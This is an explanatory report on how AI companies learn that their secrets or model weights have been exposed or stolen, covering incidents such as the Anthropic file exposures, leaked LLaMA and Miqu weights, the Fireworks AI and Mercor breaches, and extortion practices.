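If a company stores documents online and forgets to require a login, a stranger can download them without setting off an alarm, because the settings allow it. Employees are usually logged in already, so the documents look the same to them whether or not the public can read them. An outsider who tries the address without a password discovers the mistake at once, and security researchers run programs that try huge numbers of addresses and record which ones respond.

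Companies also publish software as packages, bundles of files that customers download and install. The company mostly checks that the program runs, so a customer who reads the files may find secrets it overlooked. Other incidents leave nothing online for outsiders to find, but the people involved may tell a reporter.

Researchers who find an exposure commonly practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Many companies encourage this by paying rewards. The practice developed for software flaws, where a repair removes most of the danger. Securing an exposed data store does not recover copies that other people have already made, so the length of time before someone reports the exposure matters much more for secrets than for software flaws.

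### Three exposures at Anthropic

In March 2026 Fortune found that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) traces the mistake to the system that supplied text and images to the company's website. The system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, which Anthropic had apparently forgotten to do for some files. Anyone with a little technical knowledge could query the system for its contents and download the unpublished files.

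Many of the files were discarded banners and logos. Others described a private retreat for European chief executives and an unreleased model, later announced as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic called its most capable yet. Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the material, and told Anthropic about it on a Thursday. Anthropic closed the store that same day, before Fortune published the story in the evening. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up an outside tool, and said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure or AI systems. Nolan does not report whether anyone else had copied the files or how long they had been open, so the delay before discovery is unknown.

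In the same month Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says only that a packaging error caused the leak and that the code revealed proprietary technology and internal plans. It does not specify the error, who noticed it, how long the code was available or what Anthropic did about it. Errors of this kind often happen when developers compress a program for release, which strips out the names and comments that make code readable, but leave the readable version in the bundle by mistake. Download logs would not have revealed the leak, since each download would have looked like a customer installing the product.

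Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a loss of algorithmic secrets. But Claude Code is a program that uses Anthropic's models, so its source code doesn't necessarily reveal how Anthropic trains them.

The third case involved Mythos itself. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and offered a preview to about 40 companies. In April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day it was announced, about two weeks earlier. According to Bloomberg's account, as retold in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member's job at an Anthropic contractor gave the group part of the access it needed. The group then guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices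 that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data.

The group still had access when Bloomberg published, so Anthropic had either not noticed or not managed to shut it out. Anthropic's response suggests it had not noticed, since it said it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. Davies reports in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* that Anthropic also said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond that supplier. Requests made with a contractor's permissions probably looked like normal work.

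None of these cases is known to involve stolen model weights. The Discord group could query Mythos as an approved customer could, but there is no report that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still end the group's access after discovering it.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI is an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Most of the models are open, meaning anyone can download their original weights. Customers can also train models on its machines with their own data. The company discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials and later issued a bulletin. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, dates the discovery to 6 October 2026 and the bulletin to 9 October.

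David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, summarises what Fireworks told its customers. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. It said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or the traffic passing through models in use. By its second bulletin, on 9 November, Fireworks had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The investigation found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights.

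Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, quotes the bulletin as saying "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 杨 uses a Chinese term that means "unfinished". "Incomplete" could mean fragments of a weights file, which may be useless, or a snapshot saved partway through training, which can work nearly as well as the finished model. If the affected models were adapted from open ones, the secret part was whatever the customers' own training had added. Even so, this is one of the few public statements by any company that intruders reached privately held weights.

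Fireworks attributed the attack to a criminal group that practises LLMjacking, which means stealing access to language models and reselling it. Such a group mainly looks for keys, so the intruders may have found the weights without seeking them.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a second break-in began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they moved from there to Fireworks's development machines and ran a program of their own, which affected more customer data. Claims Journal relates that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the breach included tens of thousands of files. Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day, 杨 writes. Its customers had no contract with the cloud provider and may never have heard of it, so they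 depended on Fireworks to work out what had happened and tell them.

### What Fireworks's customers learned

Three customers have described the effects on them, which differed a good deal. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) and Delgado's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (2026) describe the account Uber gave in notices to state authorities. Notion, which makes workplace software, published its own account in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), and Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, did so in *An update on our recent security incident*.

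| Customer | How it first learned | What the intruder reached | What its own alerts showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Its provider told it on 9 October, two days after the intruder got in | Driving licence images and details of 149,346 people | Nothing, because the login was valid |
| Notion | Fireworks told it on 2 November | Chat transcripts, affecting under 1% of workspaces | It mentions none; Fireworks held the data |
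| Cursor | Its own monitoring, by its account | Records of coding sessions, archived source code, support emails | Unauthorised activity, at a stage it does not specify |

Uber's notices did not name the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Uber confirmed this, although Delgado wrote the same day that Uber had not.

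The stolen licence images were in cloud storage that Uber had built for the provider and that Uber's cloud security team oversaw. Uber said the team received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials". Uber therefore depended on the provider's warning, which took two days, compared with the median of 26 days that Mandiant recorded for outside organisations in 2025. Uber cut its connections to the provider and established four days later that the intruder had reached personal information.

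Even a two-day warning was too late to prevent the theft. According to David, the intruder accessed Uber's data on 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. If Fireworks had told all its customers on the 6th to cancel their keys, Uber might have lost nothing. But Fireworks may not have known that day which customers were in danger, and a supplier with 10,000 customers will hesitate to alarm them all on partial evidence.

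Notion heard about the theft 27 days after Fireworks discovered the first intrusion and nine days after the second. Notion does not say which intrusion exposed its data. The intruder took the transcripts from Fireworks's systems, so Notion could hardly have detected the theft on its own.

Cursor's case is the most relevant to an AI developer because the company lost source code and material it was allowed to train models on. The intruder obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions from a shared store. A few of those records contained passwords and keys that nobody had removed. The intruder used those credentials to enter some of Cursor's business tools, and from there reached archived code.

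Cursor says its monitoring identified the activity, which shows that an intruder using a valid key can still be detected. Its account does not say whether it detected the intruder copying the session records or only later, in the business tools. Later detection seems more likely, because Cursor cancelled the key after it became aware of the activity, and cancelling it when the copying began would have had a good chance of stopping the rest of the intrusion.

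### First notices understate the loss

Fireworks at first found no evidence of access to customers' models, but 31 days later it found that the intruder had reached some incomplete weights. Its customers also learned the extent of the breach in stages. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a small set of data, which turned out to be made-up test material. On 6 November it warned that customers' data might be involved, and on 8 November it supplied the final set, which contained real chat transcripts. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October described an incident involving one tampered extension, which the intruder had disguised as Claude Code. The wider loss, including the source code, came out on 13 November.

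These companies may not have been hiding anything. Investigators start with the systems where they noticed the intruder and work outwards, so early findings tend to cover only part of the damage. A few days into an investigation, "no evidence of access" may mean only that nobody has yet examined the relevant logs. Anthropic was at a similarly early stage when it said that the Mythos access had not spread beyond one supplier.

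A customer that deletes its data after the first notice can also make it harder to establish later what was taken. Notion deleted all its data from Fireworks's systems on 4 November, two days before it learned that the intruder might have taken customers' data. It then relied on Fireworks to supply a copy of the affected files. A developer in the same position would want to record which weights and datasets the supplier holds before deleting them.

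### Finders who do not report

An outsider who comes across a secret may use, publish or sell it instead of reporting it to the developer. In a mild example, members of the Discord group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, but they kept their access for two weeks rather than telling Anthropic on the first day. Nolan notes that AI programming tools now make it much easier to scan for open files and spot patterns in their names. This helps both honest researchers and thieves, so a developer's mistake may be discovered sooner but is also more likely to cause harm before then.

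Criminals have an established market for stolen access to AI models. Greig quotes Google's investigators, who found that some LLMjacking groups specialise in breaking in and hand over to others who resell the access. The victims pay for the computing that the buyers use, in some cases over $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations had run up $1 million in charges before they shut the thieves out. A bill that large is a warning sign, but stolen weights don't produce one because the thief runs them elsewhere.

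Journalists and researchers can also find only what is exposed or what people talk about. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that if "some random Discord online forum" could reach Mythos, China already had, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. His only evidence was that thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use the model. But the Discord group's access became public because somebody who knew about it spoke to Bloomberg, which spies would be unlikely to do.

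## Model weights that appear online

When a thief posts stolen weights online, the theft can come to light without a tip to a reporter, because anyone who downloads the file can run it and try to work out whose it is. This happened to the American service NovelAI in 2022, to Meta in 2023 and to the French company Mistral in 2024.

### From an anonymous upload to a name

Leakers have mainly used Hugging Face and BitTorrent. Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models, where anyone can open an account under an invented name and upload files. BitTorrent is a way of sharing files without a central store. A downloader's computer uses a small file called a torrent to find other people who have the data, then collects pieces from them while passing pieces on. In both 2023 and 2024, somebody also advertised the leak on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

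Users who download a model of unknown origin look for clues to who made it. The files usually include a tokeniser, which splits text into units, and its vocabulary often differs between developers. A matching vocabulary can mislead, because a company that builds on someone else's model usually keeps that model's tokeniser. The prompt format, meaning the markers that separate a user's words from the model's, also varies between developers. An uploader can write anything in the description, but users can test different prompt formats themselves, because a model tends to answer worse in a format it never saw in training.

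Developers can also ask the suspect model and a known model the same questions, with randomness turned off in both. Identical wording or shared odd mistakes are better evidence than similar test scores, which unrelated models often have. Formal tests of whether one model was derived from another can provide stronger evidence.

Early impressions of a leaked model can be wrong. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts as shawwn, recalled that for several days most people on Twitter thought Meta's leaked LLaMA was terrible. He blamed the settings in Meta's code, which made the model ramble and repeat itself. After he changed them, he thought its answers were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-3. Before that, anyone who compared LLaMA's answers with Meta's published results might have concluded that the leak was fake.

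The owner has an easier job because it has the original. It can compute a hash of each posted file, a short code that changes if even one character of the file changes, and check whether it matches the hash of the original file. Outsiders can do this only for open models, because they have no original of a secret model to compare with. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members' archive of open models on BitTorrent, in which all 33 entries matched the hashes of the originals on Hugging Face.

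A hash also won't match if the leaker has changed the file, for instance by quantising it. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper machines. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at four bits. The owner then has to compare the weights directly or quantise its own copy in the same way.

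### NovelAI, October 2022

Anlatan runs NovelAI, a service that generates stories and pictures for subscribers. NovelAI's source code leaked in a breach on 6 October 2022. Anlatan's later complaints show that the image model's weights leaked too.

On 12 November, 37 days after the breach, Anlatan asked Google to act against the "unlawful distribution of leaked checkpoint" files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. A Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces two of Anlatan's notices to Google. They concern notebooks, documents that run code on Google's computers, which people were using to distribute the files. Other users there dismissed the person who posted the notices as a spammer, and the notices do not support that person's accusations against a different model, anything-v3.0.

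Anlatan (2022) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a notice, dated 30 November, about a project that linked to the leaked software and contained a copy of the company's server code. It was the second time Anlatan had caught the same user. The company also listed 23 forks, which are copies other users made under their own accounts. Sixteen of them had "NovelAI" in their names, but the original was called "ImageAI". Its owner had probably renamed it after most of the forks were made, so a search for the company's name could have found the forks but missed the original.

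The notices to Google show that the weights were circulating, and that Anlatan knew, within 37 days of the breach. Both delays were probably much shorter, since the code leaked in the breach itself.

### LLaMA, February and March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It sent download links to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, a torrent of the models appeared on 4chan, according to *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

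The leaker mistakenly left their own download link in the torrent. Shawwn found it among the files that had already arrived while he waited for the full download, which would have taken more than 16 hours. The link still worked, and Meta's servers sent him the models at 220 megabytes per second. He then publicized it. Meta's logs should have shown many people downloading through one approved researcher's link, and Meta could have looked up whom it had given the link to. Shawwn expected Meta to do so, but it is not known to have named the leaker.

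Meta shut off the link within two hours of shawwn's announcement. He described this in an interview on 6 March, so Meta had reacted within three days of the torrent appearing. It may have known earlier. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody had submitted a request to add the torrent link to Meta's official GitHub page.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak in public. A spokesperson said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. But in a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) named LLaMA as its property and demanded the removal of shawwn's project. The contractor who wrote the notice for Meta declared under penalty of perjury that it was acting for the rights holder. The notice therefore gave outsiders stronger evidence that the leaked files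 were real than the spokesperson's statement did.

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June, 95 days after the torrent appeared. Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'* (2023). The senators put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the copies. Their criticism is fair in one respect, because Meta had given complete files to people outside the company, and its internal monitoring could not detect what they then did with them.

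### Miqu, January 2024

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, the description gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models. One machine-learning scientist wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Others noticed how good the model was. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that early users' tests found it as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, and sometimes better than the stronger Mistral Medium, whose weights were secret.

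These clues pointed to Mistral but didn't show how the files had got out. Some people suspected that the company had leaked them itself for publicity, because it had released Mixtral through a torrent with little explanation.

On 31 January, about three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and described the file as a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark can show which customer received a copy, though Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used this one to identify the customer. He commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not ask for the file's removal.

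Mensch also said that Mistral had trained the model starting from Meta's Llama 2 and finished the main training on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so the employee could not have copied the finished model before then. Mistral confirmed the leak about three days after the model was posted, but it may have learned of the copying up to four months after it happened.

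| Leak | Earliest the leaker could have copied it | From then to posting | From posting to the owner's first known reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | 6 October 2022, if the breach began that day | At most 37 days | At most 37 days |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | At most 7 days | At most 3 days |
| Miqu | Late September 2023 | At most about 4 months | About 3 days |

The times in the last column are short because thousands of members of the public were looking for a free model, and some of them enjoyed working out where it came from. Their searching doesn't shorten the time before posting, which also counts towards the discovery delay.

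### Supposed leaks of 2025 and 2026

No developer is known to have publicly confirmed that its secret weights appeared online in 2025 or 2026. The Claude Code leak did not expose any model's weights (Fortune, 2026), and the Discord group is not known to have obtained Mythos's weights.

By the start of November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, had offered in *numbat* what they said was an unfinished copy of Anthropic's next large model. By their account, it had about 14 trillion weights and came in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes. In the description, burner22 listed only the first file and wrote that the rest were uploading. The page had 5,846 downloads in a month, though a download is not necessarily a complete copy.

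burner22 gave several reasons to believe the claim:

- **The name.** "Numbat" appears in the leaked Claude Code source as the codename of an unreleased model. But the leak happened in March, so by November anyone could have borrowed the name.
- **The design.** The uploader said the architecture was what people would expect of such a model. A forger would choose an expected design too.
- **The numbers.** The files were consistent with one another and decoded correctly. Random numbers saved in the same format would also pass this test.

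The upload's size and weight count don't show that it is fake either. The stated size works out at about 4.4 bits per weight, which fits the four-bit format the uploader described. Hugging Face counted 6.8 trillion weights, about half the claimed number, but it may have counted bytes, and the format packs two weights into each byte. It is odder that the uploader said Anthropic had converted this copy to NVFP4 to run tests on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, because Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips.

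The obvious test is to run the model, since a forger would struggle to fake one that answers as well as the best models. But running numbat would take all 772 files and, by the uploader's estimate, about 85 Trainium2 chips just to hold the weights. In 2023 anyone could run the largest LLaMA on a single chip that shawwn said cost about $2 an hour. Hobbyists identified LLaMA and Miqu partly because trying them was cheap, and may not be able to do the same with a leading model today. An expert could check the first file for patterns that training leaves in weights, but finding them would not show whose model it was.

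Anthropic could check for itself whether the leak is real by comparing that one file with its own records. It is not known to have commented on numbat. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model, partly to improve the security of its weights. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, quotes him as denying that any incident or "a credible concern that such an incident had occurred" prompted the delay. His denial makes a real leak less likely, but he was explaining the delay, not responding to burner22. Numbat is probably a hoax, though nobody has publicly proved it.

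A developer may have good reason to say nothing about an obvious fake. If it denied every false leak, people could infer from its silence that a leak was real.

Other fakes are easier to recognise. A Hugging Face page called *GPT 5.6* contained a joke description and no weights. The page also warned that supposed leaks of leading models may contain malicious software. Fake copies of openly released models can contain it too. The Hacker News (2026) reported on a page that copied the description of Privacy Filter, an open OpenAI model for removing personal information from text. The page reached Hugging Face's list of trending models and infected Windows users with a program that steals information, until Hugging Face disabled access.

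The same thing could happen to a developer's security staff while they investigate a supposed leak. The instructions for numbat include a setting that lets the uploader's code run on the user's computer. Nobody is known to have found anything harmful in that code, but an investigator should open such files only on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or company data.

### Why takedowns do not recall copies

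A takedown notice is a request that a website remove material, usually on grounds of copyright. If the site agrees, the public page disappears, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. A torrent also keeps working as long as the people connected to it have all the pieces between them.

For example, GitHub applied Meta's takedown notice of March 2023 to the whole network of 403 projects that came from shawwn's, but his project was a script for downloading LLaMA, and the weights were stored elsewhere. After Meta closed the leaked link earlier that month, shawwn copied everything in 90 minutes to storage he rented from the internet company Cloudflare, and he pointed the script there. The original torrent did not depend on GitHub either.

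Model weights can be copied and reposted within hours of appearing online. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and withdrew it the same day because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and posted it again. Microsoft knew at once what was out and where because it had published the model deliberately, but a developer whose model was stolen has to find the first copy before it can ask for its removal.

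Attempts to remove a model can also encourage people to keep and share copies. When a Hugging Face user suggested taking Miqu down, in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others promised to share it by torrent or upload it again. Anthropic's leaked Claude Code source code also spread despite mass takedowns, with more than 8,000 copies on GitHub, according to The Decoder.

Some hobbyists now preserve models systematically. The archive described in *LibreAGI* gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to open models that "can never be taken down". Both sites present themselves as archives of open models, but the same methods would keep a stolen one available.

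A website that blocks only exact copies of the original file can miss altered ones. Within days of Miqu's appearance, another user had converted it back to a larger, unquantised format, which could not restore the lost precision but gave the file a new hash. Takedowns can still make a model harder for casual users to find. They also help the developer learn how far the model has spread, because it must identify a copy for each notice it sends.

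### Thieves who keep the file to themselves

The people who posted LLaMA and Miqu had little to gain from keeping them private. The Miqu leaker, and almost certainly the LLaMA leaker, also got the files through someone with permission to use them. Companies that never send their most valuable weights to outside researchers or customers are less exposed to such leaks, so these cases show little about how the theft of those weights would be discovered.

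A spy or a rival company that steals a model has strong reasons not to publish it. If the file were posted, the developer would learn that it has a security problem, and the file may carry a mark that identifies the source. Publishing also gives away a model that the thief could have used alone or sold. If the developer doesn't know about the theft, the thief may be able to steal the next model too.

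Publishing model weights also takes longer as models grow. At an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, a 35-gigabyte model takes less than an hour to upload, while a 7.72-terabyte model takes about a week. A patient leaker could still upload the larger model, but would have more time to be noticed or to change their mind.

A thief who keeps a stolen model secret might still release it by accident, or someone else might steal or leak the copy. A hostile government might post a model on purpose to embarrass its developer or destroy the developer's commercial advantage. In either case, the developer could identify the file within days of its appearance, but the original theft might have happened years earlier.

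## Extortion demands and criminal leak sites

Extortion is the one route by which a developer learns of a theft from the thief. A criminal who wants the developer to pay has to let it know about the theft, while a thief who wants to use the stolen model does best to keep quiet. The developer can therefore learn of a theft through extortion even if no agency, researcher or supplier has noticed anything.

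### How an extortion runs

Groups vary the details, but most extortions follow the same order.

1. The criminals copy files. In a ransomware attack they also encrypt the victim's machines, so the victim needs a key from them to get back to work.
2. They send a private demand, usually by email or in a note left on the machines, with a sample of the files as proof.
3. They set a deadline and threaten to publish.
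4. If the victim doesn't pay, they name it on a leak site, a website where criminals list victims and publish stolen data to force payment.
5. They release the files in stages to keep up the pressure, or sell them.

Different groups often handle different steps of an extortion attack. Mandiant found that in 2025 the median time between one group breaking in and a second group getting access was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. In some partnerships, one group maintains the encryption software and the leak site while others carry out the attacks. The person who writes to the victim may therefore know little about how the files were stolen.

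A victim that pays at the second step may never appear on a leak site. Mandiant points out that the sites over-represent companies that refused to pay, so counting the names on them doesn't give the number of extortions.

The demand can also come long after the theft. In August 2025, criminals using the name CL0P broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's business software, and they emailed their demands in September. Other companies lost data to callers who persuaded employees to authorise a malicious application. The extortion demands, made under the name ShinyHunters, came so much later that Mandiant tracks the theft and the extortion as the work of separate groups.

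### How often the attacker tells the victim first

Mandiant gives separate figures for ransomware cases, in which attackers were the most common source of the news.

| Cases | Attacker told the victim | Victim found out itself | Others told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, 2024 | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Ransomware, 2025 | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| All other intrusions, 2025 | 10% | 53% | 37% |

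Encryption probably accounts for much of the 44%, since a company whose computers stop working soon finds the ransom note. A thief who copies model weights without encrypting anything leaves no such sign. The 10% may not be a better guide to such thefts, because most intruders in that row were not extortionists and had no reason to write to anyone.

In 2025, 10% of Mandiant's investigations involved criminals who stole data and demanded money without encrypting anything. Attackers announced themselves in 10% of the cases without ransomware, or about 9% of all investigations. If nearly all of those announcements came from these extortionists, then by this rough estimate most of their victims first heard about the theft from the thief.

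In ransomware cases, victims learned of the intrusion after a median of five days when the attacker told them, eight when another outsider did and 12 when they found it themselves. The CL0P and ShinyHunters cases suggest that a demand to a developer over stolen files alone might come much later, because the thieves can leave the network and send the demand whenever they like.

### Nvidia, February 2022

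Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large AI models, became aware of an intrusion on 23 February 2022, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022) reports that an extortion group called Lapsus$ first took credit a day later. Nvidia did not explain in its statement how it knew before the public claim. Its own monitoring may have caught the intruders, or they may have written to it privately first.

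Lapsus$ claimed to have taken one terabyte of NVIDIA's data and posted about 20 gigabytes of it, Security Affairs reported. The group appeared to hold schematics, drivers and firmware for graphics chips, according to *NVIDIA cyberattack affects employee, company information* (Henriquez, 2022). The leaked data also included more than 70,000 employee email addresses with scrambled passwords, many of which other hackers later unscrambled, according to Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach*.

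At first, Nvidia said only that it was investigating. Lapsus$ allegedly began publishing the data on 28 February, according to MSSP Alert's *Nvidia cyberattack timeline and recovery updates*. On 1 March, six days after learning of the intrusion, Nvidia confirmed that the attacker had taken employee credentials and "some Nvidia proprietary information". It confirmed the kind of material Lapsus$ had described, but not the amount.

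IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* shows that the hackers kept pressuring Nvidia after the first leak. Besides money, they demanded that it make its graphics drivers open source and remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from some of its cards. An AI developer could face a similar demand to release a model openly, which would harm it as much as a leak of the model.

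In Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022), Nvidia said it had no evidence of ransomware on its systems and expected no disruption to its business, although some news reports called this a ransomware attack. The case resembles a theft of model weights in that the company could keep working normally while criminals held its secrets.

### Mercor, March 2026

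Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a thief who breaks into Mercor may find the secrets of several competing developers.

The break-in began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A criminal group called TeamPCP stole a LiteLLM developer's credentials and published two altered versions, which collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes on 27 March. That date is probably wrong, because Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports that the intruder was in the company's systems from 24 to 30 March, and *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman,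 2026) reports that LiteLLM had stopped publishing new versions by 25 March.

On 30 March, somebody offered Mercor's database for sale on the messaging service Telegram, according to Claim Depot, a website about compensation claims. Mercor publicly confirmed a breach the next day. Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and posted samples on its leak site. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the samples appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan adds that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. TeamPCP had said it wanted to work with extortion groups, so TeamPCP and Lapsus$ may both have had copies.

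Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" the intruder, but gives no date. LiteLLM's public warning may have prompted Mercor to look for an intrusion. The intruder's access ended on the day of the Telegram offer, so Mercor may instead have shut the intruder out only after seeing the data for sale.

The table compares the criminals' claims, as Hartman and Claim Depot report them, with the account that Mercor (2026) published on 25 June.

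| Material | What the criminals claimed | What Mercor said |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 4 terabytes | No figure |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Nothing |
| Contractors' data | A 211-gigabyte user database, and 3 terabytes of interviews and identity documents | Sensitive information on "a very limited subset" of nearly five million people |
| Employees' data | A large amount, together with customers' data | None affected |
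| Customers' information | A large amount, together with employees' data | "Very limited" impact |

The Next Web writes that Mercor found about four terabytes had been exposed, but its breakdown of the data comes from court filings and the criminals. Reports of the criminals' claim also differ. Smalley writes in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that Lapsus$ claimed hundreds of gigabytes. Four terabytes is possible, because copying that much over seven days takes a connection of only about 55 megabits per second, but this doesn't show that the intruder did it.

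### What Mercor's customers found out

By 4 April, five days after the Telegram offer, Meta had suspended its work with Mercor. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was investigating but had not paused any projects, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly. The developers' main worry was that Mercor's files might reveal algorithmic secrets, such as how each of them chose its training data, what instructions it gave its data labellers, and what it was trying to teach its models.

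Mercor emailed its contractors in early April. It says it was in regular contact with its customers and gave each one findings about that customer's information, but it does not say when it first told them about the theft. The investigation ended in June, almost three months after the theft. In the meantime, a customer with good records of what it had sent Mercor could have made its own list of what the thieves might have.

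Mercor attributed the limited impact to many customers having the work done on their own platforms. But even a small loss can matter. The Discord group that reached Anthropic's Mythos model in April reportedly used information stolen from Mercor to find it. If so, outsiders were using one customer's secrets within weeks of the theft, while Mercor was still investigating.

Meta later ended all its work with Mercor, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, attributes the loss of Meta to the breach. Mercor said in a June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

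Few, if any, extortion demands over a developer's own model weights have become public, but Google's September 2026 alert gives developers reason to expect them.

### False and inflated claims

Criminals can gain from a false claim of theft, which may frighten a company into paying, attract partners or fool a buyer. In February 2024 a group calling itself Mogilevich offered source code that it said it had stolen from Epic Games, then admitted within days that it had made up the hack. In June 2024 the ransomware group LockBit said it had stolen data from the US Federal Reserve, but the files it published came from a much smaller bank, Evolve Bank & Trust. Groups also present data from old breaches as new.

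It is hard to say how often this happens, because a company's silence can mean that the claim is false, that the company is still investigating or that it has paid. As of 1 April 2026, only Mercor had confirmed that it was a victim of the LiteLLM campaign. Criminals had also named AstraZeneca and Databricks. Hartman reports that AstraZeneca had said nothing, although journalists had verified part of the data that Lapsus$ released as AstraZeneca's, and that Databricks was still investigating. Anyone counting only confirmed victims that day would have treated both claims as false.

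To test a claim of theft, a developer should first check whether the sample contains anything that was never public and does not appear in earlier leaks. Source code is fairly easy to trace because version control systems record every change, so the developer can find the exact version that matches the sample and see who had access to it. The newest item in the sample gives the earliest date on which the thief could have finished copying.

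Screenshots of a model's answers are very little proof that someone has stolen its weights, since any customer can produce them. Answers from an unreleased model show that someone had access to it, but not that they have the weights. A few hundred numbers from the weight file are much better evidence, because the developer can look for them in its own copy. If the thief has quantised the weights, the numbers will be close to the originals but not identical.

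Even a genuine sample doesn't show that the thief has the rest. A developer willing to negotiate could pick random positions in the file and ask for the numbers there. A thief with half the file would have a 50% chance of answering each request, and about one chance in a thousand of answering all ten if asked for ten. A thief with nine tenths of it would still pass ten requests about a third of the time, so the developer would need to ask for more. The thief can also refuse to answer, which wouldn't show whether they have the whole file.

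### Why payment does not settle the matter

A victim can test a decryption key it has paid for, but it can't check that criminals deleted stolen files after being paid to do so. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that seemed to show the data being deleted. In May 2025 somebody used the same data to demand money from individual school districts. When British police and their partners seized LockBit's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid.

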